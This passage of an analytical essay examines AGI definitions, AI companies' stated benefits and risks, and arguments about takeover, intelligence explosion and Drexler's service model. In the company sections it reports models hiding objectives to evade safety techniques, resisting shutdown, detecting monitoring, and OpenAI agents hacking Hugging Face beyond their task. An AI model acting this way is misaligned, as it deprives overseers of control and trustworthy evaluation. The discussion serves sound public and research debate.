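But he also hopes for more generic models, trained on data from many sources and then adjusted to a particular experiment that has produced little data of its own. He expects AI systems to serve as a staff of research assistants who may be better than we are at doing science. A staff that can work on any scientific problem has general intelligence in the sense of breadth, even if it consists of many models.

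In the spring of 2026 Hassabis said that AGI was possible within five years and would be "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*. A change on that scale would require machines that can do most kinds of work. Sullivan (2025) observes in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* that AI companies have used the pursuit of AGI to attract investment and charm policymakers. LeCun's denial that human intelligence is general, taken literally, doesn't refute that pitch. His doubts about language models would weaken the pitch, but only for companies that rely on those models.

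The benefits LeCun describes may also be harder to combine with control than he suggests. He told Manyika that a laboratory that wants breakthroughs should hire the best people, give them "a very long leash" and get out of their way, because too much direction produces only the expected results. Manyika asked whether we should eventually treat the best AI systems the same way. LeCun said we should only if the main ideas had already been found and the rest was engineering, which he doesn't believe. His answer covers today's AI but doesn't address how much freedom to give the machines he hopes to build.

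## What AI companies promise from AGI and what dangers they admit

LeCun disliked the word "general", but Meta made superintelligence its goal while he still worked there. Meta's main rivals have similar goals. They have all published some account of what they want to build, what good it will do and what could go wrong. Most promise great benefits and admit grave dangers.

### Five companies and their goals

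The oldest of their definitions is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system would need great breadth to do that, but OpenAI didn't specify whether "most" means most kinds of job or most of the money people earn. In *Our principles*, published in April, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman (2026) promised to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible. Two months later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) promised everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

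In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Google DeepMind researchers plan for a system that does at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which excludes manual work such as plumbing.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he uses the phrase to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies.

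Meta has the most demanding definition. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in July 2025 that superintelligence means AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". Kelly predicted that nobody would ever build such a machine. A system that is better than humans at some things and worse at others could meet any of the other companies' definitions, but not Meta's.

Microsoft wants narrower systems. In a November 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran its AI division, used the term "humanist superintelligence" for very capable systems that work on particular problems, mostly in one domain, within limits that people set. Kelly and Pinker expect a similar future, but they think an all-round machine won't exist, whereas Suleyman thinks people should avoid building one. In practice, the specialized systems may not be very separate from general ones. The diagnostic system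 that Microsoft announced in June 2025 as a step towards "medical superintelligence" ran on general language models.

None of the five definitions requires universal intelligence or a single ranking of all minds. Even Meta's definition can be applied one ability at a time, like Good's 1965 definition.

| Company | Text and date | Promised benefits | Admitted dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman, April 2026; Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | New science, faster growth, prosperity for everyone | New pathogens, cyberattacks, power in few hands, catastrophic risk |
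| Google DeepMind | Safety paper and company blog, April 2025 | Drug discovery, better diagnosis, economic growth, help with climate change | Misuse, AI that acts against its developers' intentions, mistakes, harm from many systems interacting |
| Anthropic | Registration statement, October 2026 | Cures for major diseases, much faster science and growth | Existential risk, biological weapons, surveillance states, economic disruption |
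| Meta | Zuckerberg's letter on "personal superintelligence", July 2025 | Help for each person in reaching their own goals | "Novel safety concerns"; a possible future in which AI replaces much of society |
| Microsoft | Suleyman's essay, November 2025 | An AI companion for everyone, expert medical diagnosis, cheap clean energy | Loss of control over systems that keep getting smarter |

Meta admits the least about the dangers. Zuckerberg's letter has only a few sentences on safety, although a separate company framework from February 2025 covers catastrophic cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

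Altman and Pachocki compare AI with electricity, which first brought light and water pumps to rural American homes and later powered the machines and computers that sped up medicine and engineering. The comparison is good evidence that one technology can bring large gains in many fields, but electricity isn't intelligent, so the comparison doesn't show that the technology has to be AGI. Their plan for an automated AI researcher is more relevant to whether AGI is needed. They believe that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, alongside its staff. A machine that could do as much of the research in medicine, energy and materials would need broad abilities.

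Pachocki (2026) writes in his September essay *An Alien Mind* that AI only has to surpass people in enough abilities to become "very useful or very dangerous"; it doesn't have to match them in everything. He also thinks that machine intelligence is not directly comparable with ours. Kelly concluded from much the same premise that "smarter than humans" means nothing, whereas Pachocki concludes that developers will find it increasingly hard to know how capable their own systems are as those systems overtake people on more dimensions.

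### The clause that ended with AGI

OpenAI's charter could leave AGI vague, but its contract with Microsoft had to define when AGI had arrived, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on it. The programmer Simon Willison traced this clause through the companies' statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover AGI if OpenAI achieved it.

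The charter's definition was a poor basis for such a contract, because neither company could easily have proved in court that a system did or didn't outperform people at "most" valuable work. OpenAI also stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from denying it. The later test of about $100 billion in profits was more precise. According to the documents Willison cites, that was the maximum profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. So in the contract "AGI" had come to mean something like the point at which OpenAI could pay off its investors. The companies could still have disagreed about whether a system met this test, because it required only that the systems be *able* to generate the money.

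In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The same agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own, and Suleyman published his essay nine days later.

The panel never had to rule. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from that phrase that the clause is no longer in effect, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. The announcement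 doesn't mention AGI, but the inference is good because declaring AGI would not change any of the new terms.

The companies' experience suggests that people can pursue AGI for years without agreeing on how to recognise it, but the companies haven't admitted that general intelligence doesn't exist. Similarly, a pension scheme that pays out at 65 rather than "in old age" avoids arguing over each case without denying that people grow old. A safety law that takes effect "when AGI arrives" would run into the same trouble as the contract.

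### Overloaded, imprecise, nonsensical

According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman was already calling the term AGI "hugely overloaded" in October 2025, when someone asked during a livestream when it would arrive. He said AGI would be a process lasting several years, then gave a more definite goal of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. By June 2026 the goal had softened to automating a significant fraction of the research.

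Amodei wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that "AGI" is imprecise and carries too much baggage from science fiction. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2025 that it was "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to announce that it had reached AGI. He said the real test was whether the world economy grew at 10% a year (a rate that would double it in about seven years).

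To tell whether someone objects to the term "AGI" or denies the thing it describes, we can replace the term with its definition and see whether they still accept the sentence. Altman still expects machines that outperform people at most valuable work, and Amodei still expects a system that is better than a Nobel laureate in most fields, so their complaint is about the word. Nadella is harder to place because his test measures only the result, 10% growth, which many separate tools could in principle produce. He could therefore hope for that growth without believing in AGI. None of the three makes LeCun's claim that people themselves lack general intelligence.

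OpenAI now uses the term "AGI" less but describes its goal in stronger terms. Euronews (2026) compared the company's 2018 charter with Altman's new principles and found less emphasis on AGI. Altman uses the abbreviation only twice, but he also writes of "truly general AI" and warns against a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. At an OpenAI event that April, a speaker said the company was now talking about superintelligence because it believed this was "very close now".

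Vague terms are also convenient. Brockman could suggest that Astra was an AGI even though Altman had called the term overloaded. Altman and Pachocki have never made clear what a "personal AGI" is. If it met the definition in the charter, everybody on Earth would have a system that outperforms people at most paid work. But in the same text, they write that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. They can hold both views, but they would need to explain what would stop employers from using such systems to automate nearly everything. If a "personal AGI" were only a very good assistant, it would raise fewer problems but be a much smaller promise.

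### Anthropic's prospectus

Under the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company, its directors and the banks that sell its shares if the registration statement for its shares is false or leaves out something important. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a statement beginning "we believe" can be false if the company doesn't believe it. Anthropic's October 2026 filing is therefore better evidence than an essay or an interview of what the company is prepared to stand behind.

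In passages that Turner quotes, Anthropic expects AI to help cure cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infections. It also reports a first result, a "molecular machine" discovered with Claude that might become a tool for gene editing. On its page for investors, Anthropic quotes the founders' statement that AI, "if managed well", could greatly increase economic growth and solve problems that have resisted generations of human effort.

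The warnings take up much more space. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335 in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. Length alone proves little, though, since the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words and nobody expects its machines to cause human extinction. Many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary matters such as keeping staff, finding enough computing power and local opposition to data centres.

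Anthropic's unusual warnings are about its models. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Anthropic admits people inside the company share the concern about existential risk. The company warns that its models could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention. It also says they have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they are safe. A catastrophe could be too expensive for the whole insurance industry to cover. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), a September report on an earlier draft, mentions models that resist being shut down. It also reports that models sometimes detect when people are monitoring them, which makes tests of their behaviour less reliable.

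The promises and the warnings partly concern the same process, using AI to improve AI. Claude already writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop" in this way as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO statement*, quotes the corresponding risk factor, in which Anthropic warns that a flaw in one model could pass into its successors and compound, and that the company might not notice that progress had sped up until afterwards. Chollet thought an intelligence explosion implausible, but Anthropic is telling investors that it plans to win through something like the early stages of one, and that it might lose control as a result.

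The filing is weaker evidence about how likely the danger is, for two reasons. First, companies get into trouble for leaving risks out but rarely for including too many, so lawyers include remote possibilities. Second, a risk factor describes harm to the company's investors, and Anthropic's shareholders might even gain if AI put millions of people out of work at other companies. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public. In their letter, though, the founders do discuss economic disruption, and they admit that preventing harm to outsiders is partly in tension with the incentives of a for-profit company.

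### Believing in the danger and building it anyway

The simple charge of inconsistency therefore doesn't apply to most of these companies, since they affirm both the benefit and the danger. Anthropic's founders derive both from the technology's power, writing that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good".

A better criticism is that the companies don't act as if they believed their own warnings. Pachocki writes that no laboratory has solved alignment (getting AI to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI has relied on reading its models' written reasoning to monitor them, and he reports that this method is becoming less dependable. Yet OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI, because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier.

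This is consistent. If dangerous AI is coming anyway, a cautious company may do more good by leading the race than by leaving it, because it can set standards and build defences. Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect themselves from other AI. But every company can reason this way, including the reckless ones, and if they all do, each helps create the race it says it can't leave. Like Ana, Ben and Cora, the companies can each be consistent and together produce a result that none of them would choose.

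The way out would be for the companies to slow down together. Pachocki wants shared safety standards and international coordination, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it has to. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. If a rival is catching up, OpenAI's decision whether to hold back will be better evidence of its beliefs than anything it has published.

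### Marc Andreessen and the toaster

The investor Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, comes closest to promising the benefit and dismissing the danger. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, he wrote that AI may be the best thing our civilisation has ever created. He promised every child a tutor with infinite patience and knowledge, every scientist and political leader a brilliant assistant, and everyone faster growth and new medicines.

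Andreessen accepts general intelligence, and his case for the benefits of AI depends on it. He cites research on people that links higher intelligence to better results in almost everything, including school, work, health, creativity and raising children. He then argues that machines can add to human intelligence and improve all these results at once, a view Pinker would call belief in a miraculous elixir.

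He dismisses the danger because he thinks AI can't want anything. He calls the idea that it will decide to kill humanity a "category error". Like Pinker, he thinks evolution made animals competitive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI isn't alive and won't come to life any more than a toaster will. He also calls the fear unscientific, because those who hold it can't say what would prove them wrong.

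Pinker allows that people will give machines goals, which is more careful than Andreessen's claim that AI has none. Andreessen is right only if having a goal requires feelings. A chess program feels nothing, but it pursues checkmate and changes its plan when its opponent blocks it. A tutor that works out what a child has misunderstood and tries another explanation also pursues a goal in this sense, and so does an agent that breaks into a computer. AI that couldn't pursue such goals would be much safer, but it would be of little use as Andreessen's tutors and assistants.

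The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answered him the same month in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. Patel agreed with much of the essay, including its claims that people exaggerate the risks of misinformation and inequality, that clumsy regulation could do more harm than good, and that it would be bad if China overtook the United States in AI. But he objected that Andreessen never seriously engages with the possibility that people will fail to control models that reach and surpass human level.

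Patel is right that "controlled by people" is the claim in dispute, so Andreessen can't use it as a premise. The word "code" makes human control sound more secure than it is. Engineers write the program that trains a model, but they don't write the model's behaviour line by line. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed", and says the results sometimes surprise even OpenAI's researchers.

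Some evidence of the kind Andreessen asked for now also exists. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, LeCun said they had only done what people asked. According to Pachocki, however, the agents respected the limit against deceiving or manipulating people but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of their training. The incident shows that researchers can test whether people control AI, and that people sometimes don't control it. It doesn't show that the agents wanted power, and it is a long way from extinction.

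Strictly speaking, Andreessen is consistent. He accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and wants to counter them with existing laws and defensive uses of AI. He thinks the greatest risk is that China will dominate AI and use it for authoritarian control. So he expects AI to be powerful enough to be dangerous when people direct it. His optimism that AI won't take over depends entirely on people being able to keep control of it.

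Andreessen later became more combative. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) he called intelligence the ultimate engine of progress. He also wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder. In August 2025 his firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In making the murder charge, Andreessen counts the people whom a delay would fail to save but not those whom a badly controlled system might kill, which is justified only if he is right about control.

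### Are the warnings advertisements?

Andreessen also questioned the motives of people who warn about AI. He borrowed a story from the economics of regulation, in which Baptists support a ban on alcohol because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it is good for business. He cast some AI executives as the bootleggers, since strict rules would protect their companies from smaller competitors. His own firm invests in some of those competitors, so he had a financial interest too.

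Other critics think that the warnings sell the product, because investors may want a share in a machine so powerful that it might end the world. Ortutay writes that the combination of enormous risk and potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. A writer for The State of AI, a website about the industry, says that talk of existential risk has done Anthropic very little harm and has set it apart from its competitors. The British politician Darren Jones called for a treaty on superintelligence in September 2026. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he acknowledged that some people saw the warnings only as "marketing hype" before companies sold their shares, but he thought governments should act whichever side was right.

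Several facts are hard to explain if the companies' warnings are only advertising, though the warnings do serve them in some ways. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Jacob Coxon gave a similar warning in 2026 when he resigned from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added, a few weeks before a sale of shares, that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

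The prospectus supports the same conclusion. If fear sold shares, Anthropic should have emphasized the dangers of AI there. But in Mowshowitz's reading, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as a routine problem, and makes Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. The Straits Times reported from the draft that Anthropic also told investors the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

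An AI company's sincerity can also be dangerous. White's online reading log, *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, quotes a commentator who thinks Anthropic sincerely believes that it alone takes superintelligence seriously enough. The commentator says Anthropic uses this belief to excuse a series of decisions that outsiders see as a mixture of cynicism and naivety. A company that thinks only it can be trusted with a dangerous technology has a reason to keep building it, whatever happens.

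A warning also isn't false just because the person giving it has a motive. A locksmith profits from warning about burglars, but the warning may still be true. A profit motive can be a reason to give a company's word less weight, but that applies equally to its promises, because a company gains at least as much from telling investors that its product will cure cancer as from telling them that it might kill everyone. A sceptic who dismisses Anthropic's warnings as sales talk therefore can't cite its forecast of cures as evidence that AI will be worth having.

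## Does danger or benefit depend on a single scale of intelligence?

Anthropic's prospectus forecasts cures and warns of catastrophe without placing anybody on a scale of intelligence. Kelly's case against a takeover, by contrast, begins with the claim that no such scale exists. Written out in steps, his argument is:

1. Intelligence is not a scalar, so no single number can rank all minds.
2. A machine could gain a decisive advantage over humanity only if intelligence were a scalar.
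3. Therefore no machine could gain a decisive advantage over humanity.

A small substitution turns it into an argument against the promised benefits:

1. Intelligence is not a scalar, so no single number can rank all minds.
2. AI could bring general-purpose benefit only if intelligence were a scalar.
3. Therefore AI could not bring general-purpose benefit.

Both conclusions follow from their premises. The critics argue mostly for the first premise, citing octopuses, squirrels and the tree of life. That premise is probably true, but it is a claim about measurement and implies nothing about takeovers or cures without the second premise. The second premise differs between the two versions, so a critic who accepts it only for danger needs a reason for treating danger and benefit differently.

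One possible reason is that a decisive advantage is comparative, since its holder has to defeat all opposition, whereas a cure only has to work. Comparing opponents requires only contests that somebody wins, though it may seem to require a scale. In rock-paper-scissors, every choice beats one rival and loses to another, so no choice beats them all. If conflicts among people and machines were like that, nobody could gain a decisive advantage. But one player could beat everyone even in a world without a scale, and the critics haven't ruled this out.

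Even if the second premise is false in both versions, AI may still fail to overpower anyone or cure anything, but the critic would need another reason to expect that.

### A machine that nobody can rank

An invented example shows how little danger and benefit depend on a single scale of intelligence. Suppose people score 100 in each of four abilities, and an AI system has the mixed scores in the second row.

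| | Software | Planning | Biology | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The system | 300 | 150 | 200 | 20 |
| Needed for an attack | 200 | 140 | | |
| Needed for a research task | | | 180 | |

The plain average of the system's scores is 167.5, well above the human level. Giving driving 60% of the weight and dividing the rest equally lowers the average to just under 99, slightly below the human level. The question of whether the system is smarter than people therefore has no answer.

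The system can still do both tasks. A system passes a task if it reaches the required score in every ability the task needs, and this rule doesn't weight the scores or add them up. The system reaches the software and planning scores needed for the attack, and the biology score needed for the research task. People fail both tasks. The system's terrible driving doesn't matter because neither task involves driving.

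Small changes to the system's scores can remove either the danger or the benefit while leaving the other. It could do the research but not the attack if it scored 130 in planning, and the attack but not the research if it scored 170 in biology. In both cases, nobody can rank it against people.

Software ability isn't a single quantity either, since a programmer can be good at databases and bad at encryption. But the scores are only a convenience. Without them, we could still ask whether the system can break into a particular network, and the answer would be yes or no.

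A real takeover would presumably need many more abilities, and one gap might be enough to stop it. If the attack also needed a score of 50 in driving, the system would fail unless it could hire a driver. A gap protects people only if the system can't buy, borrow or build the missing ability. Bostrom thought a system strong in AI research could build it.

The required scores can also change. Defenders with their own AI might raise the software score that the attack needs from 200 to 320, and the system would then fail. The research task has no opponent who can plan a defence, although bacteria do evolve resistance to drugs. So danger and benefit do differ here, because danger involves an intelligent opponent and benefit usually doesn't. This difference would be the same if intelligence could be measured on a single scale.

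### The same abilities in separate machines

Kelly and Pinker expect separate specialists, so suppose these abilities are divided among three machines. One scores 300 in software, one 150 in planning and one 200 in biology, and each scores 20 in everything else. The biology machine can do the research task alone. No machine can carry out the attack alone, because the attack requires both software and planning, and no machine is good enough at both.

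Together, the machines might carry out the attack, depending on how well they coordinate. If working together lowers each machine's scores by a tenth, their combined scores are 270 in software and 135 in planning, and the attack fails for lack of planning. If it lowers them by only a twentieth, the combined scores are 285 and 142.5, and the attack succeeds.

Specialists can also cause harm, and some benefits require more than one specialist ability. In this example the attack happens to need two abilities and the research one, but designing a pathogen might need only biology, while developing a drug needs biology, a plan for the trials and software to analyse the results. Many of the largest promised benefits also need several abilities.

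The danger also depends on who coordinates the specialists. If a person directs them, the main danger is that the person will misuse them. If a program directs them, the program and its specialists together have much the same abilities as the single system in the table, so dividing those abilities among specialists has achieved little.

### Centre fielders and chimpanzees

Several writers have answered Kelly without claiming that intelligence is a single quantity. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, used baseball to show how one competitor can surpass another in every dimension. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting, and every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them.

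A reader of the blog replied that we know what skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them, whereas neither is true of intelligence. This is a reasonable objection to any attempt to prove that a machine surpasses people in every respect. It matters less for finding out whether a machine can do a particular job, because we can test it on that job.

Felten expected machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another. If so, there may be a long period in which machines surpass people in some dimensions but not others. His baseball example doesn't cover that period.

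In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article from a chapter of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answers Kelly with the example of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. Short-term memory is an important dimension of intelligence, so by Kelly's reasoning it is meaningless to say that people are smarter than chimpanzees. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, which survive only because people let them. Kelly's own example of a squirrel that remembers thousands of acorns would work as well if practised people turned out to match chimpanzees at digits, because people cut down forests without being better than squirrels at everything.

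The chimpanzee argument shows that one species can dominate another without surpassing it in every dimension. It doesn't show which dimensions matter, and much of people's power over chimpanzees comes from cooperation and accumulated knowledge, as Chollet would point out. A machine could be very capable and still lack whatever would give it a similar advantage in a conflict with people.

Russell also connects danger and benefit without relying on a measure of intelligence. He argues that if AI had no potential benefits, nobody would build it and there would be no danger, and that if people don't deal with the risks, they won't get the benefits. His example is nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the industry added about a tenth as much capacity per year from 1991 to 2010 as it had just before Chernobyl. The comparison suggests that a limited AI disaster might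 also deprive people of many of AI's benefits, even if no machine ever tries to take over.

### An explosion without intelligence

The intelligence explosion seems to need a scale of intelligence more than any other part of the case for danger does, because it requires something to grow. Chalmers (2010) admits in *The Singularity* that the usual argument assumes one can compare the intelligence of different systems, then restates it without that assumption in a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence".

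He replaces intelligence with two narrower abilities. The first, *G*, amplifies itself, which means that a system with more of it can build systems with more still. Programming is his example. Suppose people can build a system whose *G* is δ times their own, where δ is greater than 1. If the power to build systems with high *G* rises at least in proportion to *G*, that system can build a successor that is better by the same factor, and after *n* generations

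*G*<sub>*n*</sub> ≥ δ<sup>*n*</sup> · *G*<sub>0</sub>

where *G*<sub>0</sub> is the human level. If each generation is 10% better than the last, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations.

The second ability, *H*, is one that people care about, such as doing science. *H* doesn't have to amplify itself, as long as raising *G* far enough can produce any level of *H*. If a hundredfold rise in *H* takes a thousandfold rise in *G*, it takes 73 generations instead of the 49 needed for a hundredfold rise in *G*. Even a weaker link would be enough, because a system that is bad at *H* might be good at building systems that are good at it.

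This version avoids Benthall's objection to Bostrom's equation because it needs a meaningful number only for programming ability, not for intelligence as a whole. Critics who accept that a calculator is better than people at arithmetic can hardly object to comparing programmers' ability.

In the restated argument, *H* can stand for the ability to develop medicines or the ability to take over the world. Each needs its own link to *G*, so a rise in *G* could bring the benefit without the danger, or the reverse. Chalmers calls it a substantive question which abilities are linked to *G*, and suspects that enough of them are to make an intelligence explosion interesting. He finds the link more plausible for doing science than for being happy. Researchers can now measure how far the abilities of AI systems rise together, so they no longer have to rely only on what seems plausible.

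The growth could also level off. If a 10% improvement allows only a 5% improvement, then 2.5%, and so on, the total never reaches 22%. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious objection to his premise about growth. He thinks it even more likely that people or machines will decide not to use the ability, or that a disaster will prevent them.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) concentrates on growth for the same reason. He grants that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level, and he notes that Chalmers may have shown how to do without the concept. He doubts that the growth will be fast enough for long enough. By his account, intelligence in Bostrom's model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. A well-known 1960 model of the same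 type predicted that the world population would be infinite by 2026, but it is a little over eight billion.

Thorstad does ask for a definition of intelligence when the claimed growth is extreme. In one argument he discusses, machine intelligence grows by a factor of 33 million in fifty years, and it is hard to say what besides computing power has grown that much. Claims like this require a scale of intelligence, so the critics' first premise is useful against them.

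### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel fully accept the critics' first premise. They reject any single score for intelligence as arbitrary because it depends on how one weights the tasks.

Yet they still use "general intelligence" to mean breadth of ability, which they treat as a matter of degree and find in apes as well as people. A particular purpose can also determine how much each ability should count, which a general score does not. A hospital choosing a system to read scans has no reason to care how well it drives, and neither does a government worried about a cyberattack.

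Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a bizarre mistake reveals a gap in a system's abilities but very little about the rest of them. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do, and critics conclude that it understands nothing. But people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that people lack general intelligence. The same caution applies to impressive results, because a high score on an IQ test shows only that a machine is good at IQ tests.

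If they are right, "human level" is a poor warning sign. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, warns that people who expect AI to act just like us before it becomes superintelligent may be caught off guard. The system in the invented example could carry out the attack while still failing any test of human-level ability that included driving.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that people will probably keep some advantages over AI as long as the two have different architectures, so they doubt that one system will outperform us at virtually everything. This is somewhat reassuring only if the remaining human strengths are useful in a conflict, unlike the chimpanzee's memory for digits.

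### Drexler's services

So far, neither danger nor benefit has required intelligence to be a single scale, though both have often required a broad range of abilities. A critic who accepts the benefit but rejects the danger would do better to look for something else that only the danger requires. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks this is a single agent that pursues its own goals.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a world of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some coordinate others, and some develop new services when people ask for them. Together they could eventually do anything a superintelligence could. Drexler says this would provide "the value of general-purpose AI" without the risks of agents that modify themselves.

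Translation is his main example. A perfect translator would need deep knowledge of history, psychology, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all of them. But its job is to turn one text into another and then stop. Improving it would focus its knowledge on translating and give it no reason to do anything else. So a system can have broad knowledge but still have a narrow task.

Drexler applies the same idea to the intelligence explosion. If AI can speed up every human task, it can speed up all the parts of AI research that people still do. Different tools could design chips, search for better algorithms and test the results. Together they would improve AI very quickly, without any one program rewriting itself.

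Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses it to show that a superintelligence might have terrible goals, but Drexler replies that it might also have modest ones. A machine with an unlimited goal has reasons to protect itself and gather resources, since these help with almost any goal, but a machine whose whole task is to translate a letter by noon would waste effort by doing so.

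This is a much better defence of the asymmetry than Kelly's or Pinker's, because it doesn't deny anything that the benefits depend on. Drexler calls the collection of services a form of general intelligence. He also warns that the services could empower criminals, disrupt economies and make dangerous agents easier to build, and that such problems may come sooner than people expect. He hopes that if security services are built first, they can contain dangerous agents later.

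### Can bounded services compete?

The answer depends on whether a collection of services can do the work as well as a unified agent. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model at length with Drexler, doubts that it can. He offers his own essay as an example of a task that is hard to divide. While writing it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that drew on much of what he knew and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the sentences.

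A machine might still have parts, as a brain has lobes. Ngo argues that engineers would have to give each part a job that people understand, and he expects systems that learn their own internal organisation to do better. If many services also need the same basic skills, such as reading and planning, building those skills once takes less work, and the result looks more like a single general system.

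The most serious objection to Drexler's view concerns the service that manages the others, like the coordinating program in the invented example. To combine specialists for any new task, the manager needs a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long-term plans. If it also has a goal, it can use the specialists to pursue it. Drexler's best answer is to build the manager from bounded services too, but those services would have to work together as well as a unified manager would, so the same dispute arises about them.

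Ngo sums up his doubts as a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Drexler expects people to keep at least the strategic decisions for themselves, because these rarely require a machine's speed and leaders can judge the advice they receive. Ngo replies that a company has no use for a chief executive who can't improve on the machine's advice, and might end up run by a system told to "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. A chief executive might also keep the job but approve whatever the system recommends, which would leave people formally in charge with little control. *Drexler on AI Risk*, a review on the forum LessWrong, considers military AI especially risky because each side has a strong incentive to get ahead of the other.

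Drexler reviewed his forecasts four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, one language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, since developers can adapt one broad model to many narrow jobs. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents are more valuable, but he conceded that they might be easier to build than he had thought and that companies would probably build them. He also observed that a language model has no fixed goal but can play an agent that has one, and will propose plans for world conquest if the prompt leads it to.

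One commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* gives Drexler less credit, because they think he expected millions of separate AIs but the field has moved towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity. Both descriptions are partly right. The same general models now answer single questions, as services do, and work as agents, alone or in teams, on software projects that can take hours or days. AI companies also use them to speed up their own research, as Drexler predicted, with the work spread across many tasks and no single program rewriting itself.

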